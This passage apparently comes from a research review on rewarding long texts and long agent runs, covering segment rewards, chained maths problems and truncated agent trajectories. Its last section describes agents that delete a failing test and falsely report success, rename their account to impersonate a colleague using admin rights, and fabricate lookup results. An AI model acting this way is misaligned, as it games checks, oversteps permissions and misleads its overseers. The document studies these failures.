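Lei and colleagues didn't score coherence separately either, but their models improved at a related skill, answering questions about long documents. On LongBench v2, whose documents are far longer than the training texts, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 27.6% to 31.8% and the Llama model's from 28.4% to 32.8%, though only the Qwen model improved on the longest documents. A writer also needs to use information from far back to stay consistent, but finding a fact when asked is easier than remembering to check it while writing a new chapter.

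### Cross-segment interference

*Breaking the Long Horizon* analyzes what goes wrong when one score has to train many segments. It treats a document's reward as the sum of the rewards for its segments. Write rₜ for the reward of segment t, R₋ₜ for the combined reward of all the other segments, and gₜ for the change to the model that would make segment t more likely. The policy gradient, the overall direction in which training changes the model, then divides into one update for each segment:

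Whole-document reward: update from segment t = gₜ × (rₜ + R₋ₜ)

Segment reward: update from segment t = gₜ × rₜ

The paper calls R₋ₜ, the reward from the other segments, cross-segment interference. Suppose each section of a five-section report earns 3 points on average. In one report, the opening earns 2 points and the other four sections earn 4 each. The total of 18 is 3 points above average, so training on the whole-document reward makes every section more likely, including the weak opening. Training on segment rewards makes the opening less likely because it scored 1 point below average.

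Such mistakes average out over many reports, as do the undeserved penalties for good segments in the earlier ten-segment example. But if good sections tend to occur together, the variance of the total can grow with the square of the number of sections, so the total is much noisier for long reports.

However, R₋ₜ can include useful feedback as well as interference, because a section can affect the scores of later ones. For example, a clear definition in the first section of a report may improve the fourth. A section can't affect the scores of sections written before it, so a developer can safely leave those scores out. Many reinforcement learning methods drop earlier rewards and keep later ones for this reason.

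The segment method drops both. This gives it the one-step horizon of MONA, but its judge doesn't estimate how a section will affect the rest of the document. Training can therefore penalize a section for not following from the earlier text, but doesn't reward it for setting up later text.

### How much of the gain came from smaller units

To test segment rewards, the researchers trained three models to write reports from outlines with three to six section titles. For each section, a model received the user's request, the full outline and the earlier sections, then wrote eight versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each version from 0 to 5 on whether it kept to the section title, followed smoothly from the earlier text, and addressed the request. All eight versions continued the same text, so their scores differed only because of the new section.

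For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with GRPO and a single score for the whole report. They also tried segment rewards with one overall score per section instead of three. The table shows results, on a scale from 0 to 100, for DeepResearch Bench, where models write multi-chapter reports from documents they receive in advance.

| Model | Before training | Whole report, one score | Each section, one score | Each section, three scores |
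| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 31.2 |

Every model did best when trained with rewards based on three scores per section. Switching from one score per report to one score per section added only 0.5 to 2 points, and using three scores per section instead of one added another 1.1 to 2.4 points. For the largest model, most of the gain came from using three scores.

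Training on sections was also more stable. Whole-report training of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed after about 80 steps unless the researchers penalized the model for drifting from its original version. With the penalty, whole-report training leveled off at a quality score of about 3.3, while section training reached about 4.3. Section training took longer per step but needed fewer steps, so it finished in 4.4 hours, compared with more than 5.6 for whole-report training.

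In another control, the researchers tried to separate misplaced credit from noise. The judge scored every section, but they added up the scores and gave all sections the same advantage. They also increased the number of candidates to match the number of sections, which should reduce noise.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One score for the whole report | 33.4 | 63.7 |
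| Section scores, added up | 34.2 | 68.8 |
| Section scores, applied separately | 35.6 | 70.6 |

Adding up section scores, before any section received its own credit, accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement on WritingBench and about a third on DeepResearch Bench. *Breaking the Long Horizon* concludes that variance alone doesn't explain the advantage of section rewards, but its control, which used extra candidates, can't establish this. When other sections vary independently, their interference is itself noise. The paper also estimates that noise can grow with the square of the number of sections, so the extra candidates may not have been enough to offset it.

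Ping and colleagues also compared segments with whole texts, but used direct preference optimization. They borrowed step-by-step feedback from work on mathematical reasoning. A smaller model wrote several candidates for the next segment, and Llama-3.1-70B rated each one on seven principles. The preferred candidate and another became a training pair, and the process continued with the next segment. When the preferred candidate had a low rating, Llama critiqued it and the smaller model rewrote it.

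The baseline used pairs of complete texts, in which the preferred text was the best of four. The table shows the quality scores GPT-4o gave to texts of at least 4,000 words on LongBench-Write.

| Training | Llama model, 8 billion parameters | Qwen model, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 79.2 | 78.1 |
| Pairs of whole texts | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| Pairs of segments, no critiques | 79.5 | 80.2 |
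| Pairs of segments with critiques, average of three settings | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Pairs of segments with critiques, main setting | 85.1 | 85.4 |

Without critiques, segment pairs did slightly worse than whole-text pairs for the Llama model and slightly better for the Qwen model. Most of the advantage appeared after a much larger model helped rewrite the preferred segments. The three settings differ in how low a segment's rating had to be before it was rewritten, and the main results come from one setting that did much better than the average.

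In both experiments, more informative feedback brought larger gains than smaller units alone, which brought modest ones. Smaller units may make such feedback easier to provide, since a critique of one section can be more specific than a critique of a whole report. But neither experiment tested the alternative of giving a whole report several scores or a detailed critique.

### What the segment judges checked

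In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, the segment judge receives the earlier sections along with the new one, so it could detect a contradiction between them. The paper describes its coherence score as covering consistency with the earlier text, but the judge's instructions mention only smooth logic and a natural transition from the context. A section could therefore score well on coherence even if it contradicts a figure given two sections earlier.

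The instructions for the whole-report judge covered usability, relevance and fluency but did not mention coherence. The comparison therefore varies both the judging criteria and the amount of text behind each score.

DeepResearch Bench scores completeness, insight, instruction following and readability. Readability is the closest of these to coherence, and it fell from 41.8 to 39.3 when the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model without the coherence score.

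But the improvement in readability over whole-report training depended heavily on the evaluator. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also supplied the training rewards, scored the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's reports at 39.1 after section training and 34.5 after whole-report training. A Qwen evaluator scored them at 37.7 and 37.4. Section training's overall advantage shrank less, from 2.2 points to 1.2. The models may have learned to produce features that Gemini scores highly, such as headings and bullet points. In the paper's two examples of better writing, the main difference is that section training produced numbered or bulleted lists where whole-report training produced solid paragraphs.

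Three people also ranked reports for each of 100 requests. They preferred the reports from section training to those from whole-report training in 56% of comparisons. If the 300 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 62%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the three people judged the same reports.

Section training may also have left the models unprepared for their own mistakes. During training, the earlier sections came from the dataset, but at test time a model has to continue its own text, including any errors. The models may also have had little practice with long contexts, since the paper lists a maximum sequence length of 4,096 tokens and sections averaged about 1,480. If that limit covered both input and output, a model writing the fourth section couldn't have received the first three in full.

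Segment size also mattered. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the overall score rose from 34.3 with two segments to 37.0 with six, then fell to 33.2 with eight and 33.6 with ten. The researchers suggest that very small segments harm a document's coherence. This fits the worry about one-step rewards, because with smaller segments, more of a document's quality depends on connections between segments, which no segment's score covers. However, the score was slightly higher with ten segments than with eight, and the test used only one model.

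Ping and colleagues included an explicit check for contradictions. After selecting a segment, the 70-billion-parameter judge extracted facts from it and added them to a memory that covered the whole text. The judge then checked the candidates for the next segment, starting with the highest-rated one. A search program divided each candidate into 128-word chunks and found the chunks closest in meaning to each stored fact. The judge compared these chunks with the fact and moved on to the next candidate if it found a contradiction.

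This gives the judge far more relevant information than an isolated excerpt, but it could still miss some contradictions. Ana's call from Lisbon may not be similar enough to the statement about her brother's death for the search to connect them. The memory also leaves out facts that conflict with the judge's own knowledge. That rule makes sense for an essay on history, but in a fantasy novel it could exclude invented facts that later chapters need to be consistent with.

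A greater weakness is how the researchers formed the pairs. The preferred segment had to pass the consistency check, but they chose the rejected segment at random from the other candidates. Suppose the highest-rated of four candidates contradicts an earlier fact. The second-best becomes the preferred segment, and the contradictory candidate has only a one-in-three chance of being chosen as the rejected segment. If it isn't chosen, the model learns nothing about that contradiction from the pair. Always pairing a consistent segment with an inconsistent one would give a clearer signal, as Xia and colleagues' reward model for stories suggests.

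One of the tests, LongGenBench, measures something close to global coherence. Models write long texts while following instructions that apply at specific points. For example, a year of diary entries might have to include a visit to the farmers' market every five weeks, starting in week 10. Before preference training, the Llama model included the visit in week 10 but omitted it in week 15. After training with segment pairs, it included both. The table shows overall scores for following such instructions.

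| Model and length of text | Before preference training | Pairs of whole texts | Pairs of segments with critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 16,000 tokens | 9.8 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama, 32,000 tokens | 10.0 | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen, 16,000 tokens | 31.0 | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen, 32,000 tokens | 18.9 | 22.3 | 24.3 |

Segment pairs did better in all four cases, but whole-text pairs provided most of the Llama model's improvement. The training segments came from texts of at most about 8,000 tokens (four segments of 2,048 tokens each). Some of what the models learned therefore carried over to texts up to four times as long, although even the best scores were low.

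In direct comparisons, human judges found the models' texts more consistent after segment training 61.7% of the time and less consistent 21.6% of the time. But the baseline was the models before any preference training, so these results don't show that segment pairs are better than whole-text pairs for consistency.

### Rewarding a chapter and its notes

Wan and Chen measured contradictions in whole stories before and after training on individual chapters. In most of their experiments, they did no further training and gave existing models a list of facts as notes on the story so far. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write with these notes.

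They prepared 256 story premises and had the untrained model write the first nine chapters of each story. In training, the model started from a random point in a story, wrote the next chapter, which could be any from the first to the tenth, and then updated its notes. Unlike the report writers, it practiced continuing chapters written by a model with the same weaknesses.

Three judges, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the result from 0 to 1. C is the new chapter's consistency with the earlier ones, Q is the quality of its writing, and S is the accuracy of the updated notes. If the chapter was within 20% of the requested length, its reward was:

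R = ½ × (C + Q)/2 + ½ × S

The reward was zero if the chapter had the wrong length or the model failed to finish the task. A chapter with scores of 0.9 for consistency, 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for notes would receive a reward of 0.775. The consistency judge could give at most 4 out of 10 to a chapter with an explicit contradiction, so a contradiction in this chapter would reduce its reward to 0.65 or less. The judge was told not to count lies, dreams or disputed testimony as contradictions.

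Half the reward depends on the notes, which the model relies on when it writes later chapters. This partly makes up for the short horizon, because a chapter earns credit for something that helps the rest of the story. But if the notes list an unexplained clue, the reward doesn't depend on whether a later chapter explains it.

To test the training, the researchers had the model write 20 complete stories of about 10,000 words at each of four points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro counted contradictions in the stories using the researchers' revised version of ConStory-Bench and scored writing quality separately.

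| Training steps | Types of error per 10,000 words | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.6 | 15.6 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 4.60 |
| 32 | 9.3 | 14.4 | 4.86 |
| 48 | 7.7 | 12.1 | 5.20 |

Contradictions fell by 22% over 48 steps, and quality rose slightly. This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that rewarding parts of a text can make the whole more consistent. The model wrote the test chapters itself, so the improvement held even when its earlier chapters contained mistakes.

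The evidence is limited. The experiment used one model and one training run, and the researchers compared all four versions on the same 20 prompts. Contradictions rose by 1.1 in the first 16 steps, which gives some idea of how much the figures vary by chance. The training judge and the test judge also come from the same model family, so the writer may have learned to avoid the contradictions those models detect.

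The experiment also doesn't show which part of the reward helped. Wan and Chen didn't train a version without the notes score or the consistency score, or one with a score for the complete story. The test also stayed within the training horizon, because stories of 10,000 words have ten chapters and the model had practiced writing each of the first ten. They don't claim any improvement for longer stories.

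A better model would probably have made more difference than the training. With the same tools and at the same length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 6.4 contradictions per 10,000 words without additional training, about half the small model's best rate.

### Learning to plan the whole

Training on sections or chapters teaches a model to carry out a plan, but not necessarily to make one. The report writers in *Breaking the Long Horizon* received a finished outline. In Wan and Chen's test, all four versions used the same outlines, written by the untrained model. If an outline left a murder unsolved, a chapter could still earn a high score by following it. LongWriter-Zero had to make its own plans, so its whole-text reward could favor those that led to better texts.

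*SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to plan, write and refine a text in separate stages. A tree search tries alternatives at these stages and passes a quality assessment of the finished text back to the steps that led to it. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on each step.

The result estimates a step's value, much as *CollabLLM* scores a reply by continuing the conversation. A plan can get credit for the text it leads to, even if nobody can tell from the plan alone that it is good. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the final assessment. If the judge overlooks a contradiction between two distant chapters, the tree search will pass the mistaken score back to every step that produced them.

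SuperWriter reports that its model outperformed larger ones in automatic and human evaluations, and that training individual steps contributed to the gain. The evaluations measured overall performance, so they don't distinguish better planning from better prose.

### Comparing the experiments

| Source | What the judge saw | What training rewarded | Evidence about coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
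| Wu and colleagues, *LongWriter-Zero* | the whole text | the whole text, including its plan | no separate measure |
| Lei and colleagues | the whole text and a reference text | the whole text | no separate measure |
| *Breaking the Long Horizon* | a section and the earlier sections | each section | readability 4.5 points higher than with whole-report training according to one evaluator, 0.3 according to another |
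| Ping and colleagues | a segment, the earlier text and a memory of facts | the better segment in each pair | 0.4 to 2.7 points better than whole-text pairs at following instructions across a long text |
| Wan and Chen | a chapter, judged against earlier ones, and its notes | each chapter and its notes | contradictions per 10,000 words down from 15.6 to 12.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, *SuperWriter* | the final result | each step, according to the final result | better overall performance, with no separate figure for coherence |

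We can't tell from the rows which unit of reward is best, because the models, prompts and tests all differ. In Lei and colleagues' own tests, LongWriter-Zero averaged 76.7, compared with 84.5 for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But their model had already reached 82.2 before reinforcement learning began, by imitating good texts, including WritingBench's own training set. Most of its lead therefore wasn't due to using comparisons with a reference as rewards instead of separate scores.

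Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, but many change more than one thing. *LongWriter-Zero* gave its final model extra pretraining on books as well as whole-text rewards. The extra pretraining alone doesn't explain that model's lead over imitation, since it raised the imitation-trained model's Arena-Write rating only from 964 to 971. *Breaking the Long Horizon* changed the judge's instructions along with the unit of reward, and *LongDPO* used critiques from a larger model to improve the preferred segments.

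AI judges supplied or helped to supply the rewards in all of these experiments and also did most of the testing, a problem that better controls for the model and data wouldn't solve. Lei and colleagues reduced the risk by testing with different judges from the one used in training, and by repeating the training with another judge, which produced almost the same average (84.3 instead of 84.5). The gain is therefore less likely to be explained by a preference peculiar to one judge, but all the judges could still share a weakness, such as overlooking contradictions between distant passages when they aren't instructed to look for them.

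## Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

A developer could avoid long texts in training by giving feedback only on complete short tasks and relying on the model to apply what it learns to longer ones. OpenAI's book summarizer came close to this. Feedback on the opening 6% of each book was enough for it to summarize whole books, but its tasks hardly changed from one level to the next. Some reward models can also rank texts longer than those they trained on. A harder test is whether a model trained on short tasks can complete a long one in which each step depends on the last. Mathematics suits this test because researchers can link short problems into a chain and check the answer with a program.

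### Chains of school mathematics problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built such chains from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one chain, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so she is paid $10. The next problem is about a wallet that costs ten times that amount. The buyer is $5 short, and 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that someone sends to two friends twice a week. The final answer is 1,040 pages a year, and a mistake in any of the three problems will normally make it wrong.

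The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, in five stages of 200 steps. They started with single problems, then moved to chains of two, and so on up to five. They rewarded only correct final answers. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing power to train each of three other versions, one only on single problems, one only on chains of five, and one on a random mix of all five lengths. The table shows the percentage of chains each version solved.

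| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One to five, in stages | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

Training on single problems made the model more accurate on those but barely improved its accuracy on chains of problems. If mistakes were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve 0.828², or about 68.5%, of chains of two. The untrained model solved about half that share. In one chain, it correctly worked out that a bill came to $20 but then began the next problem with 5 instead of 20.

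Motwani and colleagues therefore separate the ability to solve a problem, p, from the ability to keep track of earlier results at step j, σⱼ:

P(first j steps correct) = P(first j − 1 steps correct) × p × σⱼ

For chains of two, this gives σ₂ = 0.351 / 0.828² = 0.51 before training. σ₂ is 0.49 after training on single problems and 0.79 after training in stages. The calculation assumes that problems are equally hard alone and in a chain. By this measure, feedback on single problems didn't improve the model's tracking of earlier results.

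The stages matter because a model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all fail. With 16 attempts per chain and 3.6% accuracy, the chance of at least one success is only 44%, if all chains are equally hard. After training on chains of up to four, the model was 9.2% accurate on chains of five, which raises that chance to 79%. In a simplified mathematical model of this process, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with length when training starts on the longest chains, but only in proportion to length when training proceeds in stages. The proof assumes that practice on shorter chains can't improve tracking at later steps, so it isn't evidence for that assumption.

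Some of the improvement extended to chains longer than any in training. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, mostly because the model got the first three problems right more often. The fully trained model solved only 3.5% of chains of six. With 128 attempts per chain, it solved more chains of six to eight than the untrained model or one trained on single problems.

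The researchers also tested the model on tasks that nobody had built as chains:

| Test | No training | Single problems | Chains, in stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 64.2 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic P2 (harder word problems) | 43.1 | 47.6 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2024 (a contest for strong high-school students) | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Propositional logic | 22.9 | 12.4 | 47.1 |
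| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 35.0 | 35.3 | 37.9 |

The doubled score on AIME 2024 means the model solved between one and two more of the 30 problems per attempt. Its geometry score fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. The method also raised the accuracy of a Llama model of the same size on chains of two from 11.8% to 35.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on harder problems, the method did only slightly better than ordinary training, scoring 31.4% against 29.0% on chains of four.

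### How far chains fall below the product

Larger models trained to reason at length had the same weakness in 2025. In *R-HORIZON* (2025), researchers tested 25 of them on chains of problems and counted a chain as correct only if every answer in it was right. R1-Qwen-7B solved 93.6% of single problems from MATH-500. With independent mistakes, it should solve this share of eight-problem chains:

0.936⁸ = 0.589, or about 59%

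It solved 11.8%.

Accuracy doesn't always fall so far below the product. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, solved 93.7% of single problems from AIME 2024 and 69.2% of chains of five, close to the 72% expected if mistakes were independent. On AIME 2025, it solved 92.3% of single problems but only 29.2% of chains, compared with a product of 67%. Memorization may explain part of the difference. In these chains, the link between two problems adds a constant that restores the second problem's original number, so its answer never changes. A model that has memorized the published problem can answer it without the previous result, and some models did solve later problems correctly after getting earlier ones wrong. The chains in *h1* avoid this by changing the numbers and recomputing the answers.

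Most mistakes occurred within a problem rather than in carrying its result to the next one. Accuracy on chains of unrelated problems also fell below the product, but by less, so some of the loss comes from having to write a long answer. Models used too many tokens on the early problems and sometimes stopped before reaching the last. On more than half of the problems, they never looked back at an earlier one.

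The researchers then trained R1-Qwen-7B with GRPO on either single problems or chains. The reward depended only on the last answer, except in the final row.

| Training | MATH-500, single | MATH-500, chains of 8 | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, chains of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 16.4 |
| Single problems | 95.6 | 8.4 | 57.9 | 16.7 |
| Chains of two | 95.4 | 21.4 | 65.4 | 34.1 |
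| Chains of four | 94.6 | 50.6 | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Chains of two, all answers must be right | 95.0 | 26.8 | 64.6 | 38.8 |

Training on single problems raised the AIME score by almost ten points but didn't help on chains, and accuracy on chains of eight fell. After training on chains of four, the model reached 50.6% on chains of eight. Training on moderately long tasks therefore carried over to longer ones much better than training on single problems did.

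Both projects keep costs down by reusing short problems, but they give feedback on the long chain. Only their single-problem baselines test feedback on short tasks, and those baselines show little or no benefit for chains. The method also depends on being able to calculate the right answer for a chain, which a developer can't do for the ending of a novel made by joining good short stories.

### When short tasks teach combination

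Experiments with other tasks have mostly had similar results. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on single skills reached 14.8% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of them, while the same amount of training on combinations raised accuracy to 42.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that learning operations on data structures separately is not enough for learning to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each one but still struggled with problems that required both. Transfer was better when the two skills were conceptually close.

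Training on short combinations of problems can improve performance on longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of problems solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. A 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary training solved 58.5%.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) describes a case in which training on small problems did carry over to larger ones. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to reach 26 (3 × 7 + 5). Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practiced with, and arrangements of operations they had never seen. They remained weak at expressions that nest toward the right, such as 9 − (8 − (5 − 1)). Short tasks may have been enough here because even a small Countdown problem requires the player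 to use one result in the next calculation, whereas a single GSM8K word problem gives no practice in carrying its answer into another problem. If so, a four-sentence story in which a later sentence could contradict an earlier one would be better practice for a novelist than four unrelated sentences.

### Cutting an agent's training examples short

A developer who has long examples may still train on only the first part of each to save time. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured what this loses for agents that edit and run programs in a terminal. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,400 completed runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without ratings or rewards, and varied only how many tokens of each run it saw.

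The paper proves an upper limit on the trained model's error over complete runs, compared with the best model of its kind. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from cutting runs short. It assumes the worst case among models that imitate the visible part equally well, since these can behave very differently afterward. The second is the error from learning with limited data, which grows with the variety of situations in the visible part and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

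A shorter cutoff gives a better guarantee when it reduces the error from limited data by more than the error that cutting adds. Suppose that cutting runs in half adds an error of 0.05, and that the error from limited data is 0.12 for half runs and 0.20 for full ones. The limits on total error are then 0.17 and 0.20, so half runs are better. With four times as many runs, the errors from limited data halve to 0.06 and 0.10, the limits become 0.11 and 0.10, and full runs are better.

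This is a guarantee about imitation in situations the stronger model encountered, not about success at tasks. It also includes a multiplier for how much a small error early in a run can grow later, and that multiplier can be very large. Dang and colleagues present the bound as a way of identifying the trade-off and tested the effect on task success separately. They gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for such agents:

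| Tokens kept per run | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 10.2 hours | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| 8,192 | 21.7 hours | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| 12,288 | 35.4 hours | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| 16,384 | 50.8 hours | 110 | 26 | 9 |

Repeated evaluations varied by two or three successful attempts, so the gain up to 12,288 tokens is clear, but the last two rows are effectively tied. Two other sets of tasks showed the same pattern.

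Between the two longest cutoffs, the total barely changed, but some tasks gained a combined 18 successes and others lost 19. On a task to modernize a Fortran program, where the build has to fail before the agent can repair it, successes rose from three in eight to seven in eight, probably because longer examples include more recoveries from failure. On a web-scraping task, the model trained with the 8,192-token cutoff succeeded every time, while the one trained with the 16,384-token cutoff succeeded only five times. In some failed attempts, the 16,384-token model had a working program and broke it by continuing to make corrections.

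A further experiment suggests that the longest examples were not harmful in themselves. The researchers continued training the 8,192-token model on all the longer runs, cut at 16,384 tokens. It succeeded 123 times, compared with 110 for the model trained at that length from the start. Using only the 75% of runs whose later parts the model predicted best gave 126 successes, while a random 75% gave 122 and the least predictable 75% gave 114. Starting with short examples and then lengthening them accounts for most of the gain, as with the chains of mathematics problems. But the two-stage models also had extra passes through the long runs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training order from the effect of more training.

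### Reading long inputs

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once. Giving a one-line answer to a question about a 500-page contract requires a long input but perhaps very few steps. Research on "long-context" training is mostly about tasks like this, and its results on short feedback are more encouraging than those on chains.

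*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that fine-tuning on short examples alone badly damaged the model's ability to use long inputs, which it had gained in pretraining. Making just 0.1% of the examples long gave the best balance between short and long tasks. After that, direct preference optimization using only short comparisons did no harm. The short comparisons therefore preserved an ability the model already had, which is a weaker result than teaching it one.

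Alibaba used only short instructions for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5, partly because long ones were expensive and partly because few reward models could judge answers to them. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that this still made the model's responses to long inputs fit human preferences significantly better. "Short" may be misleading, since the report also calls fine-tuning examples of up to 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words, short.

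Long preference data can add to these gains. In *LongReward* (2024), training on a mix of short and long comparisons improved a model's performance on long inputs, and the model followed short instructions about as well as one trained on short comparisons alone. *LongPO* (2025) transfers a model's preferences from short inputs to long ones. Models trained this way scored 10 to more than 20 points higher on long-input tasks than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or direct preference optimization. Models can also keep their ability on short tasks after training for much longer inputs, as *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) shows for models that accept up to a million tokens.

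*SoLoPO* (2025) proves that training on preferences with a short input can limit the error on the same preferences with a long one. The proof assumes that the better answer is at least as easy to recognize from the short input as from the long one. That assumption is reasonable when the short input contains the relevant paragraph and leaves out distractions. It fails for Ana's telephone call, because raters who see only the last sentence can't tell which version is better.

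### Writing long outputs

A model that can read a long book can't necessarily write one. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than 2,000, though all could accept far longer inputs.

To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of the same collection of example answers, removing those above a given length:

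| Longest example answer | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

Raising the limit on example length from 1,000 to 2,000 words added less than 2% of the examples and doubled the longest output. Pretraining had included much longer texts, so the model evidently learned when to stop from the examples. This limit on output length comes from imitation, but it also affects feedback, because raters can't compare 10,000-word answers if the model never writes any.

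Bai and colleagues removed the limit by adding 6,000 long examples to the training data, most of them between 2,000 and 10,000 words. GPT-4o wrote these one paragraph at a time from a plan. Models trained on them could write more than 10,000 words. In early 2025, *WritingBench* still found that most models stopped at around 3,000 tokens, although the length of the input made little difference to the quality of their writing. Newer models write much more, and GPT-5 averaged about 9,000 words per story on ConStory-Bench.

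Longer output is not automatically coherent. In a test of the method that produced the examples, GPT-4o's coherence scores were about 2% lower when it wrote one paragraph at a time than when it wrote the whole text at once. Writing this way, it sometimes repeated points from earlier paragraphs. When it wrote each paragraph without seeing the others, coherence fell by about 6%.

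## Feedback on long agent runs

An agent's steps can change things outside its own text. A novelist who finds a mistake in chapter 2 can rewrite the chapter, but an agent that has sent a message or made a payment can't undo it by correcting its plan. An early mistake can also go unnoticed for longer. A wrong setting in a program may have no effect until another part of the program uses it, hundreds of steps later.

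*The Horizon Gap* defines coherence for agents as keeping actions consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and plan. An agent can lose coherence by contradicting itself, forgetting an earlier decision, or drifting from the request through steps that each look reasonable.

### A repair that drifts

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find out why some customers pay twice, and to fix the fault. The agent takes 200 steps, including these:

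| Step | What the agent does | Why it looks reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Reads the server log, where every double payment comes from two clicks less than a second apart | It needs evidence |
| 12 | Finds code that repeats a payment request after a timeout, and writes in its plan that this code causes the double payments | Repeated requests are a common cause |
| 40 | Removes the code | The plan calls for it |
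| 60 | Deletes a test that fails because it expects a repeated request | The shop no longer repeats requests |
| 200 | Runs the remaining tests, which all pass, and reports success | The tests pass |

Customers who click twice still pay twice, and customers whose payment times out now lose their order. The log and the plan contradict each other, much like the first and last sentences of Ana's story. By step 60, the agent is changing the shop's tests to fit its earlier edit, which has little to do with double payments. A reviewer who sees only that step and a summary of the plan would probably approve it.

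*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run with a similar pattern. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed it to Alex, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

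The run contained 98 actions, but only the new account name and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the name back, and repeating a step afterward can do further damage. Ordinary software can label a payment request so that a second copy has no effect, but an agent rewrites the request each time, and the new version may not match the label.

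### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In most, the agents tried to answer questions using tools such as a web browser. For each run, Anthropic's Claude read the full record and located the earliest error that led to the failure.

The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 42% of runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 26%, it made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never performed, and in 11% it misread or dropped an observation.

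The median gap between an error and the failure was 67% of the run. The study generally counts the step that delivers the bad result as the moment of failure, so the gap doesn't show how long the errors were hard to notice. Many of the runs were short, with a median gap of 5.5 steps and a maximum of 126. For longer tasks, Wang and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

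In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents did not act on this evidence in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, an agent responsible for checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

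The sample contains only failed runs, so the 88% probably overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general. An agent that notices a contradiction in time may succeed, which would keep its run out of the sample. The figures also depend on Claude's reading, and the study didn't measure how well human annotators would agree with it. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of those.

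The timing of the evidence matters for a reviewer who sees only part of a run:

| When contradicting evidence first appeared | Runs | What a reviewer would have to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| by the time the error entered | 32 | the step and everything before it |
| after the error, but before the failure | 36 | later steps as well |
| not before the failure | 27 | sources outside the run, or the record of how the agent got its facts |

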